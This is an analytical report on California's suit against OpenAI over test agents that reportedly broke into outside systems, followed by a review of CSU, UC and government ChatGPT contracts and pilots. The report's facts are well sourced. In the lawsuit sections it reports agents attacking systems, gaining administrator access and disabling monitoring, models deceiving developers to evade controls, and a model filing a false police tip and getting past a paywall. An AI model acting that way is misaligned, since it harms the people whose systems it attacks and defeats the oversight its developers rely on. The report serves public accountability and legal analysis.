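An unlawful practice is one that breaks another law. SB 53, the law on the most advanced AI models that Newsom signed in September 2025, is an obvious candidate. It requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and to report critical safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The conduct Bonta alleges regarding the Preparedness Framework resembles the conduct this law covers. The title page of the complaint cites only the Unfair Competition Law and a Civil Code section on nuisance, but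 Bonta could still argue that OpenAI's practices were unlawful because they violated SB 53.

SB 53's reporting rules may fit the attack less well. They cover loss of control only when it causes death or bodily injury, whereas the agents attacked computer systems. They also cover some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. SB 53 therefore does not require companies to report every serious security incident that an agent causes.

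For the nuisance claim, the state must show that OpenAI caused a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right the public shares. The interference must affect a whole community or a considerable number of people. Polluting a river that supplies a town is a typical example.

Bonta argues that almost anything connected to the internet could be at risk the next time OpenAI loses control of its agents. He has named power grids, emergency infrastructure, hospital systems and financial institutions as possible targets (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). OpenAI could reply that the known attacks reached a limited number of organisations and that no disaster on this larger scale has happened. The court may then have to decide how likely a disaster must be for testing that could cause it to count as a nuisance.

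The unfair competition claim looks easier to prove than the nuisance claim, because much of it depends on comparing OpenAI's statements with its records. The nuisance claim would apply an old legal idea to a new kind of danger, and if it succeeded, it could affect how every AI company in California tests its models.

### What the state wants from the court

Bonta is asking for orders that would change how OpenAI works, as well as for money.

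| Request | What it would require |
|---|---|
| Injunction | OpenAI stops the practices the court finds illegal and changes how it operates |
| Abatement | OpenAI removes the danger that makes its testing a nuisance |
| Disgorgement | OpenAI gives up profits it made from those practices |
| Restitution | OpenAI returns money that people and organisations lost because of them |
| Civil penalties | Each defendant pays $2,500 for each violation |

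Barmann reports that the state is also seeking damages, but the complaint's title does not mention them.

The penalties depend on how the court counts violations. If it treated 80 incidents as 80 violations and held both defendants responsible, they would owe a total of $400,000. But California courts have sometimes counted each person who received a misleading statement as a separate violation. By that count, a statement that misled a million people could cost each defendant up to $2.5 billion.

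For OpenAI, the orders could matter more than a penalty at the low end of that range. For example, an order to pass an outside inspection before each major test could delay its next models. The same order could also prevent another attack, which is the main way the suit could benefit the public.

### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem "identified by every major AI lab". He called the problem "misaligned model activity", meaning that an AI system acts against its developer's instructions or goals. In a statement quoted by Smalley, OpenAI said it had published a technical report on the attack and an independent report, notified affected organisations and strengthened safeguards in its research systems. It has also created a framework for identifying and disclosing further incidents.

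On 25 September OpenAI announced a pause in training its most capable models, and it ended the pause on 1 October, according to Headwaters Wire. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) attributes the pause to a research model having gained limited internet access. This was two months after the Hugging Face attack, so OpenAI's first round of fixes had not been enough.

OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and uses its strongest models to look for weaknesses in the barriers around them. It can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It reviews each model before moving it from research to internal use, and again before release. These changes directly address the failures Bonta describes and could help OpenAI in court, because a judge has less reason to order a company to remove a danger it has already dealt with. Bonta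 could answer that OpenAI made confident promises about its testing before July too.

OpenAI has a point when it says other companies have the same problem. Four days before Bonta sued, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in the same court, under the same unfair competition law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites press reports that an Anthropic model submitted a false tip to the Philadelphia police and that Claude got past a paywall to reach Georgia's vote count data. The nonprofits also write that several AI companies were investigating hundreds, and then thousands, of attacks and similar incidents.

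OpenAI's rivals may have similar weaknesses in their monitoring. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has told Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them, according to Johnson (2026) in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*.

But OpenAI can't defeat the suit just by showing that other companies did the same. The deception claim depends on what OpenAI told the public about its own tests, and OpenAI's own agents carried out the attack on Hugging Face. Bonta also has to start with one company, and OpenAI's attack lasted for days and led to a formal investigation. OpenAI's argument would be stronger if Bonta learned of equally serious conduct by another company and did nothing. His office says it is monitoring whether the rest of the industry complies with state law.

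### How California can sue OpenAI and buy from it

Constantin and Faisal both noted that the lawsuit and the contract came close together. The state could do both because the elected attorney general decides whom to sue, while a department under the governor negotiates technology contracts.

The court will decide whether OpenAI broke the law and what it must change, while CDT had to decide whether OpenAI's offer met its requirements for office AI tools, such as those on price and security. CDT's original requirements could not have accounted for the attack, because companies had to submit their proposals by 31 March, more than three months before it happened. CDT still had time to ask about the attack before it finalised the contract on 1 December.

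California's rules for excluding suppliers tend to require a court ruling. The Public Contract Code, for example, lets state agencies suspend bidders convicted of crimes such as fraud or bribery in connection with public contracts. The bans that Newsom's March order asked officials to propose would also require a court's finding, so Bonta's complaint would not trigger either rule.

It is less clear how much weight CDT could have given the conduct behind the suit. Public buyers usually have some freedom to judge whether a supplier is trustworthy enough for the job. CDT could probably have asked OpenAI for its incident reports and considered them without treating Bonta's allegations as proven. If it did, a short public account of what it learned would help counties that lack the security staff to make the same checks.

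A state has good reason not to automatically disqualify a company it sues, because automatic disqualification would let its attorney general cut off a supplier by filing a complaint, before the company had a chance to defend itself. Anthropic made a related argument in its dispute with the Pentagon.

A rule based on incidents would be fairer than one based on lawsuits, but CDT would have to apply it to Anthropic too. If the reports cited by the nonprofits are accurate, California would have questions to ask about Claude, which the state has offered to agencies since June. The number and seriousness of the incidents could still justify treating the two companies differently.

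### Whether the purchase weakens the safety case

A critic could argue that California is undermining its own lawsuit. Bonta says OpenAI's testing endangers the public, while CDT makes it easier for every city and county to buy from OpenAI. OpenAI could cite the contract in court and in sales pitches to other governments.

The contract probably won't help OpenAI much as a legal defence, because it is not evidence of how the company tested its models or whether it described those tests honestly. A state can keep using a manufacturer's vans while suing the company over pollution from its factory. Bonta also has not argued against using AI. He said at his press conference that tools like OpenAI's have "enormous potential" but that companies must develop them safely, according to Lecher (2026) in *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack*.

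Refusing to buy ChatGPT would also do little to protect an agency from the danger described in the lawsuit, because an AI agent that escaped during a test could attack a county's computers whether or not the county was a customer. The contract helps OpenAI only if agencies order ChatGPT.

The critic's argument about bargaining power is stronger. A statewide contract is valuable to OpenAI, so CDT could have asked for something in return, such as prompt notice whenever the company loses control of an agent. That notice might have given the state some of the information that Bonta says he could not get by subpoena. The contract may already include such a term, and an agency can check before ordering. If it doesn't, CDT could ask for one when it next negotiates with OpenAI.

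The contract could weaken Bonta's message to the public, even if it does not weaken his legal case. In his newsletter of 22 November, Bonta wrote that "OpenAI put growth and speed ahead of safety", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Less than two weeks later, OpenAI announced that it was "proud to support" California's public servants. A resident who read both could reasonably wonder whether the state thinks the company is safe to deal with.

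### Whether the suit concerns the product agencies buy

Supporters of the purchase can answer that Bonta is suing over research models under test, while agencies are buying ChatGPT Enterprise. The complaint supports this distinction, since Bonta says in it that OpenAI adds safeguards to released models and removes them during tests. A planner asking ChatGPT to shorten a memo is also doing something very different from a researcher testing whether an agent can break into a computer.

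But some of the allegations concern systems and promises that customers rely on. If agents obtained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems, an agency about to upload its documents has good reason to ask whether those systems held customers' data, though the allegation does not mean that the agents saw any. Bonta also says OpenAI's statements about its safeguards misled customers and the public. California's agencies are now customers, and much of what they know about OpenAI's security comes from OpenAI.

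OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally could disable monitoring. An agency that uses only the chat window takes on little of this risk. An agency that uses Codex lets a model change files and run programs, so it should find out who can see what the agent does and how quickly they can stop it.

An AI company usually develops a model in research, then trains it further and adds safeguards before selling it, so a model that OpenAI was testing in July could be on sale by December under another name. Bonta calls the models in the attack "experimental versions" of OpenAI's models, which leaves open whether OpenAI later released them or built products from them.

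Even if it did, the attack would not show that the released version was unsafe for office work. The extra training and safeguards might have fixed the problem, and a model that writes summaries has far fewer chances to do damage than one being tested for hacking. An agency could ask OpenAI whether any model in its account came from one involved in the 80 incidents, and what changed before release. CDT's short risk form is unlikely to prompt these questions because it covers how a department will use a tool, not how its maker tests models.

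Other lawsuits concern ChatGPT itself. Eight states, including Arizona, Iowa and Nebraska, sued OpenAI on 14 October, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. According to Boone, the states allege that the chatbot harms children, gives adults dangerous medical advice, and has encouraged people to hurt themselves or others. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will continue to improve the model. Florida had sued in June, accusing the company of releasing a product it knew could harm consumers.

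These cases involve the public's use of ChatGPT, so they have little bearing on an employee who uses it to check a spreadsheet. They would be much more relevant to a county that wanted a chatbot on its website to answer residents' questions about health services. The county would need to test how the chatbot responds to someone in distress, even if Bonta lost his case.

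## California State University's ChatGPT contract

California State University (CSU), the country's largest public system of four-year universities, has been buying ChatGPT for its students and employees since the start of 2025. Its first contract is public, and there are figures on how many people took up the offer. No such figures are available yet for the statewide agreement. CSU pays a fixed sum for ChatGPT Edu, the education version, while agencies under the statewide agreement pay for usage.

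### What the university pays

OpenAI and CSU's trustees signed the contract on 17 January 2025. CSU paid $1.92 million for 40,000 users in the first half of 2025 and $15 million for 500,000 users in the following year. When OpenAI and CSU announced the contract in February, it was ChatGPT's biggest deployment to date, according to Fore and Suarez (2025) in *ChatGPT's biggest deployment yet*.

The price fell from $8 per user per month in the first period to $2.50 in the second, which may be partly because the product was more limited. CSU could upgrade individual users to the "standard" version of ChatGPT Edu for another $5.50 a month, which brings the price back to $8.

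In May 2026 CSU renewed its ChatGPT contract for three years at $13 million a year, according to LAist's *CSU renews contract with OpenAI, meaning three more years of ChatGPT*. The new contract covers up to 675,000 users, which works out to about $19 a year per eligible user, down from $30. CSU can cancel each year with notice. Students can keep their accounts for up to a year after they graduate.

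Other universities have paid more per person. A licence at one University of California campus costs $144 a year, down from $240, according to UC Davis' *New ChatGPT Edu Agreement Offers Expanded Features, Lower Cost, New Terms*. The private University of Southern California agreed to pay $3.1 million a year for 80,000 people, or about $39 each, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A $17-million bet brought ChatGPT to CSU campuses* (2026).

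### The cost per person who uses it

The $19 figure assumes that all 675,000 places are filled. CSU has about 470,000 students and 63,000 employees, so many of the remaining places are probably for recent graduates. The Orion, Chico State's student newspaper, reported that people had activated more than 140,000 accounts by September 2025. A year later, roughly 47% of students and staff had activated accounts, according to Torres (2026) in *CSU system renews $39M OpenAI contract*. The table divides the $13 million annual price by different counts of users.

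| Who counts as a user | People | Cost per person per year |
|---|---:|---:|
| Everyone the contract allows | 675,000 | $19 |
| Current students and employees | 533,000 | $24 |
| People with activated accounts | About 250,000 | $52 |
| Regular users, if half of activated accounts are in regular use (an invented share) | About 125,000 | $104 |

CSU pays the same $13 million in every row. Activation also overstates use, because it includes people who logged in only once. One student told the Los Angeles Times that he had used his university account once.

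### What the survey found

In autumn 2025, researchers at San Diego State University, a CSU campus, invited everyone in the system to take an anonymous survey about AI. California State University's *Ahead of the Curve* (2026) reports responses from 80,626 students, 6,085 faculty and 7,349 other staff, or about 17% of students and 21% of employees. People chose whether to respond, so those with strong views may be overrepresented.

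About 84% of the students surveyed used ChatGPT, but only about a quarter of those said they used CSU's version, according to NPR's *This big university system is embracing AI* (2026). The vast majority used the free one. More than half of faculty and two-thirds of staff used the official accounts. If these shares held across the whole university, roughly 130,000 to 140,000 people would use the official accounts, which is close to the number activated by that September, so the respondents seem fairly typical, at least on this question.

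Staff are the closest match to state employees, since they work in areas such as finance, IT and clerical support. They were also the most positive group:

| | Students | Faculty | Staff |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Use AI regularly | 53% | 59% | 64% |
| Report a positive effect on their learning or work | 64% | 56% | 72% |
| Want formal training | About 50% | About 70% | 82% |

These are opinions about AI in general, and most respondents had used several tools. The researchers did not measure hours saved or mistakes made, so a department cannot use the 72% figure to estimate how ChatGPT would affect its output. The low use of official accounts among students is more directly useful, because it means a government that offers a protected version of ChatGPT cannot assume people will stop using their personal accounts.

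### Data, confidentiality and security

These clauses come from the 2025 contract, and CSU may have changed some of them when it renewed. CDT negotiated separately with OpenAI, so its terms may differ too. CSU's contract is still a good guide to what an agency should look for.

OpenAI may not train AI models on anything CSU's users enter or receive. It can use this material only to provide the service, obey the law and enforce its policies, unless CSU explicitly agrees to more. But a data processing addendum lets OpenAI use information derived from users' personal data to improve its systems and services, once that information no longer identifies any person or the university. If the addendum conflicts with the main contract, the addendum takes precedence. A department that handles residents' letters may want to check whether CDT accepted the same exception.

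OpenAI keeps ChatGPT data during the contract and must delete it within 30 days of the contract's end. It agreed to store CSU's content in the United States "to the extent possible". That wording would not meet CDT's rule for moderate-risk and high-risk uses.

The contract treats whatever users enter or receive as confidential. OpenAI can share it only with employees, contractors and agents who need it, and must tell CSU immediately if anyone subpoenas university data. OpenAI's order form is marked "confidential & proprietary", but LAist obtained the price through public records. Reporters may be able to get agencies' orders under the statewide agreement the same way.

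OpenAI must tell CSU within 72 hours of learning that someone has used or disclosed university data without permission. It must also reimburse the university for investigating the breach and notifying the people affected. Under this clause, OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face attack only if its agents had also reached CSU's data. A state agency that wants to hear about every loss-of-control incident would need a broader clause.

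### Liability

The contract caps each side's liability to the other at the amount CSU paid in the previous 12 months. The cap does not apply to gross negligence, wilful misconduct, breaches of confidentiality or promises to cover certain third-party claims. For most of the second period, CSU's cap was at least $15 million.

The same clause would give a state agency much less protection, because agencies pay only for usage. A department of 1,000 light users would pay about $2,400 a year at the rates used earlier for GPT-6.1 Sol. If CDT's contract based the limit on each agency's own payments, that department could recover no more than $2,400 for a failure outside the exceptions. The confidentiality exception would probably cover leaked case files, but probably not a day of work lost to an outage.

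CSU also accepted sole responsibility for deciding whether ChatGPT's answers are accurate enough to use. A benefits office that agreed to the same term would have little chance of making OpenAI pay if a wrong answer led the office to refuse a valid application.

### Leaving the contract and keeping the price

The annual right to cancel is a valuable addition because CSU could not cancel the first contract at will. It could leave if OpenAI broke the agreement and did not fix the problem within 30 days, substantially reduced what the product could do, or weakened its security. It could also leave if the state legislature stopped funding the contract.

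State agencies need that right less because they have no minimum order. They would benefit more from CSU's terms for when the contract ends. OpenAI must let the university export its data, and must then destroy the remaining copies and confirm their destruction in writing.

The clause on renewal prices would be the most useful one for CDT to copy, if it has not already. The first contract did not renew automatically, but if CSU chose to renew with at least half as many licences, OpenAI had to keep the same price per licence. CSU eventually negotiated a lower price. A similar clause for state agencies would preserve the free accounts and the 50% usage discount after the current offer ends, but it would also need to limit list prices.

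### Objections to the contract

Martha Kenney and Martha Lincoln, two professors at San Francisco State, organised a petition to end the partnership. It had more than 3,300 signatures by April 2026, over half of them from CSU students and employees. Faculty argued in the petition that ChatGPT Edu is "not designed, trained, or optimized for education", according to Local News Matters (2026). Kenney also objects to AI's environmental impact and the use of copyrighted work to train it. She says a chatbot that helps students take shortcuts cheats them "out of an education".

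Much of the dispute was about money. CSU faced $144 million in budget cuts when it renewed, and the state had put off a planned 5% funding increase. The contract's annual price of $13 million equals about 9% of those cuts, so cancelling it would not have solved the university's budget problem. But the same money could employ 100 lecturers, assuming $130,000 each in pay and benefits.

University officials say the contract gives students equal access to good AI tools. Zach Justus, who runs faculty development at Chico State, agrees that without it, students with more money would have an advantage. This is a fair argument for paying for some access, but a weaker one for buying access for everyone, since most students who answered the survey were using the free version.

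Critics also questioned how CSU chose OpenAI, because the university signed the first contract without competitive bids. University leaders called the partnership "a huge branding opp[ortunity]" in an internal planning document from December 2024 that NPR obtained. Ed Clark, CSU's chief information officer, said the university chose OpenAI because it was the most cost-effective option. The prices at Davis and the University of Southern California support the view that CSU got a good deal, but only bids could have shown whether another company would have charged less. CDT avoided this problem by inviting proposals for its statewide contracts.

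Some faculty worried about safety. One professor cited lawsuits linking ChatGPT to suicide and psychological harm, and said CSU might put itself in an "ambiguous legal position" by giving the product to every student. OpenAI's main promise in the contract to cover claims by outsiders concerns intellectual property, so CSU might have to defend itself if a student said ChatGPT had harmed them. Taiyo Inoue, a mathematics professor at Cal Poly Maritime Academy, however, says the same risks are why faculty should help shape how universities use AI.

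Students complained about inconsistent rules. The Cal State Student Association wrote in February that some professors encourage AI while others penalise any suspected use. When CSU renewed the contract, its chief financial officer, Patrick Lenz, promised clear guidance, but a spokesperson had no further details. In September Torres described an engineering student whose thermal systems professor encouraged AI and whose ethics professor threatened serious consequences for using it. A state department could have the same problem if its managers set different rules for the same kind of work.

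Clark told NPR that the petition did not reflect overall opinion at CSU, and pointed to the majorities in the survey who said AI had helped them. But the researchers had not asked whether people supported the contract, and about 65% of the students and 59% of the faculty were sceptical that AI benefits education overall. The university's generative AI advisory committee of students, faculty and staff unanimously recommended renewal, which is better evidence of support.

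The dispute continued after the renewal. In June, faculty were seeking protection against AI tools replacing them, Zinshteyn (2026) reported in *Cal State faculty push to prevent AI tools from replacing them*. Students at San Diego State protested against the contract on 20 October, according to Hyson (2026) in *SDSU students call on university system to cancel contract with OpenAI*.

### The University of California's lower price

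The University of California (UC), a separate system, has had a three-year systemwide agreement with OpenAI since June 2024, with two optional one-year extensions. On 19 November 2026, three days after the attorney general sued OpenAI, UC announced a new agreement. UC will pay $1.2 million for the year starting 1 December, according to the Daily Bruin's *UC signs deal with OpenAI to expand AI access, lower costs* (2026). All students and faculty will get full access to ChatGPT Edu, according to LAist's *UC gives students free access to ChatGPT* (2026).

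CSU pays almost 11 times as much as UC. At CSU's rate of $19 per person, $1.2 million would cover about 62,000 people, and UC has several times that many students. The two contracts may allow different amounts of use, but CSU still has a strong case for asking OpenAI to match UC's price, and its right to cancel gives it some bargaining power.

UC's faculty also objected to the process. Susannah Scott, who chairs the Academic Council, wrote that the faculty's Academic Senate learned of the final decision an hour before the announcement. She said members disagreed about the deal but shared a concern about how the university had made the decision. The university says it will work with the Senate as it introduces the tools.

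### CSU's bill at the state's prices

Under the statewide agreement, CSU would pay nothing for accounts nobody opened. With 250,000 users at the medium level of use from the earlier examples, its bill would be $6 million a year, less than half what it pays now. At the heavy level, it would be $60 million. The two pricing methods would cost CSU the same if the average user's usage cost $52 a year, a little over twice the medium level.

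Agencies therefore cannot use CSU's steady $13 million bill to forecast their own. Figures on CSU's token use would help them choose a spending limit, but nobody has published any.

CSU could try both methods. As a public university system, it can apparently order ChatGPT Enterprise for its employees under the statewide contract. Covering all 63,000 of them at medium use would cost about $1.5 million a year. CSU could ask for that quote, and for UC's price for its students, before its first chance to cancel, probably in mid-2027.

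## Effects on public employees' work

CSU can count the people who opened ChatGPT accounts, but measuring how much the accounts helped them is harder. OpenAI predicts that public employees will save time on administration, and the California Department of Technology wants AI tools to help them work more efficiently and improve customer service.

*Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026) reports that 68% of the public employees it surveyed across several countries had used generative AI at work. In the UK, the share rose from 22% in 2023 to 55%.

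Several governments have tested whether the tools save time. Most asked staff to estimate how much time they saved. Only a few compared staff who had the tools with staff who did not, and fewer still timed the work.

### Pennsylvania's 95 minutes a day

Pennsylvania gave ChatGPT Enterprise to 175 employees in 14 agencies during a yearlong pilot that ended in March 2025. Participants estimated that it saved them an average of 95 minutes a day, according to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Lessons from Pennsylvania's Generative AI Pilot with ChatGPT* (2025).

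Participants made this estimate in an exit survey. The state did not time their work or survey a control group, so the only comparison is with how long participants thought the work would have taken without ChatGPT. They were also volunteers, and the state warns that they did not represent its workforce.

The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration Leads the Way in Responsible, Ethical Use of AI* gives an average saving of 95 minutes per day "while using ChatGPT". It is not clear which days this covers, but it probably means the days on which people used ChatGPT. Only 30% of participants were "superusers", who used it consistently for many tasks, while 48% used it as needed. Someone who saves 95 minutes on only one day of a five-day week saves an average of 19 minutes per working day.

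Participants also estimated that they spent 35 minutes a day using ChatGPT. The state has not explained whether they had already subtracted this time from the 95 minutes a day they reported saving. If they had, 35 minutes with ChatGPT replaced 130 minutes of other work. If they had not, their net saving was 60 minutes.

The average time saved may also depend on who takes part. In the first phase, about 50 human resources and IT employees reported saving 105 minutes a day, according to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania. The average for the whole pilot, which included other kinds of staff, was 95 minutes.

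Some of the pilot's results are easier to check. Employees used ChatGPT to help reduce 93 IT policies, which filled more than 500 pages, to 34. This should help companies that have to comply with the policies, although the state could have merged them without AI. A human resources employee also built a version of ChatGPT that could search 3,600 job descriptions to help answer questions about classifying jobs.

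The state has since expanded its use of AI tools to more than 3,000 employees, including 721 with ChatGPT Enterprise, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How more than 3,000 Pennsylvania state government employees are using AI* (2026). Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, told the Inquirer that politicians would find it hard to announce that a pilot had failed. Unsuccessful pilots may therefore get less publicity, which is a reason to be careful with governments' reports on their own pilots.

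### North Carolina's treasurer

North Carolina's Department of State Treasurer ran a smaller trial of ChatGPT from March to June 2025. The 36 participants estimated that they saved 15 to 30 minutes per day at first and 30 to 60 minutes or more by the end, according to the department's *Lessons from NC Treasurer's Office Generative AI Pilot with ChatGPT* (2025).

This is weaker evidence than Pennsylvania's. The department collected only 38 surveys over several rounds, about one per participant, and had no control group. North Carolina Central University analysed the data, which gives the results some independence from the treasurer. But one participant comment also appears word for word in Pennsylvania's report from four months earlier. The university used Pennsylvania's pilot as a model, so someone may have copied the comment by mistake, but the duplication makes the report harder to trust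 as a separate source.

The results for individual tasks are more informative than the average. One employee said comparing two documents took 20 seconds instead of 20 minutes. Reviewing a vendor's audit request took 30 to 40 minutes instead of 90. The department also says it found millions of dollars in potential unclaimed property during the trial. It could test this claim by counting how much money it returned to the owners.

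OpenAI's *Six linguists, twenty-five agencies, one translation engine* (2026) cites the figures from both states without mentioning that they are participants' own estimates. A California department that sees the figure of 95 minutes a day in a sales presentation should therefore not use it in its budget.

### Minnesota's translation office

Minnesota's Enterprise Translations Office has six linguists who translate documents for state agencies, mainly into Spanish, Somali and Hmong. ChatGPT writes a first draft and a linguist corrects it. Agencies used to wait weeks for a translation and now get one in under 48 hours, or in under two hours for some urgent requests, according to Minnesota IT Services' *Voice for All* (2024).

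ChatGPT was only part of the reason translations got faster. The state says the earlier delays came from each agency having to contract with outside vendors for its own translations. Setting up a central office with its own linguists would have removed much of that wait even if they had translated everything by hand.

With ChatGPT, a Spanish or Somali translation that used to take staff two hours now takes about one, and a Hmong translation takes two hours instead of four, a state official said in Route Fifty's *4 questions to ask before turning to AI for translation services* (2026).

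Halving the work could still be essential to the office. OpenAI says the office handles 400 to 600 requests a month. If the average request took two to four hours by hand, 500 requests would take 1,000 to 2,000 hours a month. Six full-time linguists have about 960 hours between them. With ChatGPT, the same requests would take 500 to 1,000 hours, so the office could handle nearly all of them itself instead of sending the excess to vendors.

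The office's director, Adam Taha, estimates that it saves the state $120,000 to $140,000 a month on vendors. Like the shorter wait, this saving comes from both the new office and ChatGPT. The state would need to subtract the linguists' pay to find the net gain.

Taha also ran a blind comparison, in which native speakers rated ChatGPT's Spanish translations above those by humans alone. The accuracy of its Somali drafts rose from about 90% to 94–95% as linguists fed their corrections back to it. OpenAI has not published how many people rated the translations or how the office measured accuracy.

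Minnesota's case is more convincing than the average minutes from Pennsylvania and North Carolina because the office started with a specific problem and can count requests, hours and vendor bills. A California county with a translation backlog could copy this approach, starting by recording how long its translations take now.

### The UK's Copilot trials

The UK government ran larger trials of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams. Copilot is a different product from ChatGPT, but civil servants used it for similar office work.

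In the biggest trial, 20,000 employees in 12 organisations had Copilot for the last three months of 2024. They saved an average of 26 minutes a day, according to the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025). The UK government quoted the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, as saying that AI tools were "saving civil servants time every day".

This average also comes from users' estimates. The 7,115 people who answered the survey chose from ranges such as "more than an hour". The Government Digital Service took the middle of each range and counted the highest as 60 minutes. Only 2% of respondents had not used Copilot at all, while usage records show that about 20% of licence holders had not used it in the previous month, so keener users were probably more likely to answer. If the inactive 20% saved nothing and everyone else saved 26 minutes, the average per licence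 would be 21 minutes.

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions went further by surveying both 1,716 Copilot users and 2,535 non-users. It adjusted for differences between them, such as job, grade and enthusiasm for AI. *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) reports that users saved an average of 19 minutes per day on eight routine tasks. The department estimated larger savings for searching for information (26 minutes) and writing emails (25 minutes), so the 19 minutes may be an average per task rather than a daily total.

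When the department asked users how much time they saved, 30% said more than an hour a day, 33% said 30 to 60 minutes and 27% said less than 30 minutes. These answers average about 37 minutes when calculated with the Government Digital Service's method. If the 19 minutes estimated by comparing users with their colleagues is a daily total, users' own estimates were almost twice as high.

The comparison has weaknesses too. The staff given Copilot had volunteered or been nominated by colleagues, the department had no measurements from before the trial, and both groups reported their own results. The trial also left out frontline staff, such as those in job centres, so it gives little guidance to a California benefits office that wants ChatGPT for caseworkers.

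For *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), the Department for Business and Trade asked staff to keep a diary of every task they did with Copilot for a week. It had 1,000 licences available and received 300 usable diaries. About 30% of the licences went to randomly chosen staff, who were as satisfied with Copilot as the volunteers were.

The department also corrected for wasted work. If an employee spent half an hour making an image and never used it, the department counted that time as lost. It did the same for tasks people did only because they had Copilot. This correction reduced the average saving on data analysis from 2 hours per task to 0.6, and on brainstorming from 2.1 hours to 0.5. Copilot still saved 1.3 hours on drafting a document, but scheduling a meeting took 0.6 hours longer with it.

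Savings per task add up only if people use the tool often. On an average working day, 30% of licence holders used Copilot, and the average was just over one action per person per day.

### Trials that timed or tested the work

The business department also watched 11 employees do short office tasks, six with Copilot and five without. An analyst who did not know which group had done the work scored it from 1 to 5.

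| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Summarising reports | 12 min 37 s | 41 min 34 s | 4 | 2.5 |
| Writing an email | 7 min 30 s | 7 min 43 s | 4.3 | 4 |
| Making a slide | 10 min 47 s | 18 min 30 s | 1.5 | 5 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 25 min 1 s | 20 min 33 s | 1.5 | 2.7 |

Copilot saved 13 seconds on an email in this test, while staff had estimated in their diaries that it saved about 12 minutes. Each group had only two or three people, so one fast or careless person could change any of these results, and they are only a rough check on the diaries.

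A field experiment found a similar difference between reading and data work. In *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025), people using generative AI for a document task finished 34% faster than a control group, and human evaluators scored their answers 17% higher. On a data task, they were no faster and the quality of their answers was 12% lower.

These results support OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT can help employees review complex documents. They offer less support for its suggestion that employees use ChatGPT to manage budgets. However, both tests are from 2025 or earlier, and California's agencies will use much newer models, which may be better at spreadsheets. A finance office could check this by giving ChatGPT last year's figures, for which the office already knows the right answers.

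Researchers have also tested AI on benefits work, which is closer to what California's counties do. In a randomised trial, 125 caseworkers answered hypothetical client questions, and some saw answers written by a chatbot, according to Nava, the company that built the chatbot. It explained the rules of programmes such as Medicaid and food assistance, using sources that Nava had checked. The chatbot improved caseworkers' accuracy by an average of 40%, with the largest gains on the hardest cases, reports the Digital Government Hub, an online library of government technology projects.

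Nava's chatbot also had a 14-week trial in Los Angeles, where use tended to fall over time. A tool that gives good answers in a test can still save little time if caseworkers stop using it. ChatGPT Enterprise might also do worse than Nava's chatbot unless a county gives it equally reliable sources.

*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with adjudicators, the officials who decide benefits claims. The researchers found that AI may reduce variation between adjudicators. This could make decisions fairer, but only if the adjudicators do not all repeat the same mistake. The researchers argue that agencies need to test such tools rigorously in the setting where staff will use them.

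### Errors and the time spent checking

Staff in all the US and UK office trials found errors in the AI tools' output. A participant in Pennsylvania who asked ChatGPT for legal cases got cases that did not exist or did not contain the law it described. The participant said its answers on legal questions "were almost never correct". Another participant found that ChatGPT had made up the years of experience a lawyer needed to qualify for a job.

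In North Carolina, a participant found that ChatGPT's comparisons of two documents were correct but "not always complete". Most of the claimed saving, from 20 minutes to 20 seconds per comparison, disappears if an auditor has to reread both documents to look for missing changes.

In the UK business department, 22% of staff who kept a diary had seen Copilot present false or misleading information as fact. Another 43% had not, and the rest were unsure, did not answer or had not used Copilot. These figures do not measure Copilot's error rate, because they count people rather than Copilot's answers, and people may have missed some mistakes.

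Checking sometimes takes less time with AI. Staff in the business department said they spent less time checking in 51% of cases where Copilot wrote an email and 48% of cases where it transcribed or summarised a meeting. They spent more time checking in 30% of cases involving slides and 29% of those involving computer code. Some said they did not check everything, especially work they were not going to share.

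CDT requires departments to have a qualified person review what the tool produces. Sharma questions whether reviewers have enough training to spot subtle errors. A parks planner who asks for a summary of a report instead of reading it cannot tell whether the summary is wrong. The review rule would be more useful if departments required checks against the original for anything that leaves the office and allowed lighter checks on rough notes.

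### What the saved minutes are worth

A department can convert saved time into money by multiplying the hours saved per day by the number of working days and the hourly cost of an employee's time. Suppose an hour costs $50 and an employee works 220 days a year. The table starts with Pennsylvania's 95 minutes and applies invented but plausible corrections, each on top of the last.

| Assumption | Useful minutes per working day | Value per employee per year |
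|---|---:|---:|
| The employee saves 95 minutes every day | 95 | $17,400 |
| The employee uses ChatGPT only two days in five | 38 | $7,000 |
| The true saving is half the employee's estimate | 19 | $3,500 |
| Half the saved time goes to other useful work | 9.5 | $1,700 |
| None of the saved time goes to other useful work | 0 | $0 |

The correction for self-reporting roughly equals the gap between users' own estimates and the 19 minutes saved in the UK work department, if that figure is the daily total. If employees also forgot to count five minutes of checking per working day, the time saved would fall from 19 minutes to 14, worth about $2,600.

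The effect on output depends on both how much time employees save and how they use it. In the work department, 89% of users who saved time said they spent at least some of it on other work. Some staff in the business department used it for training or a lunchtime walk. The business department found no robust evidence that the savings made it more productive, and colleagues without Copilot had not noticed an improvement. However, the department did not set out to measure productivity, so it could have missed a gain.

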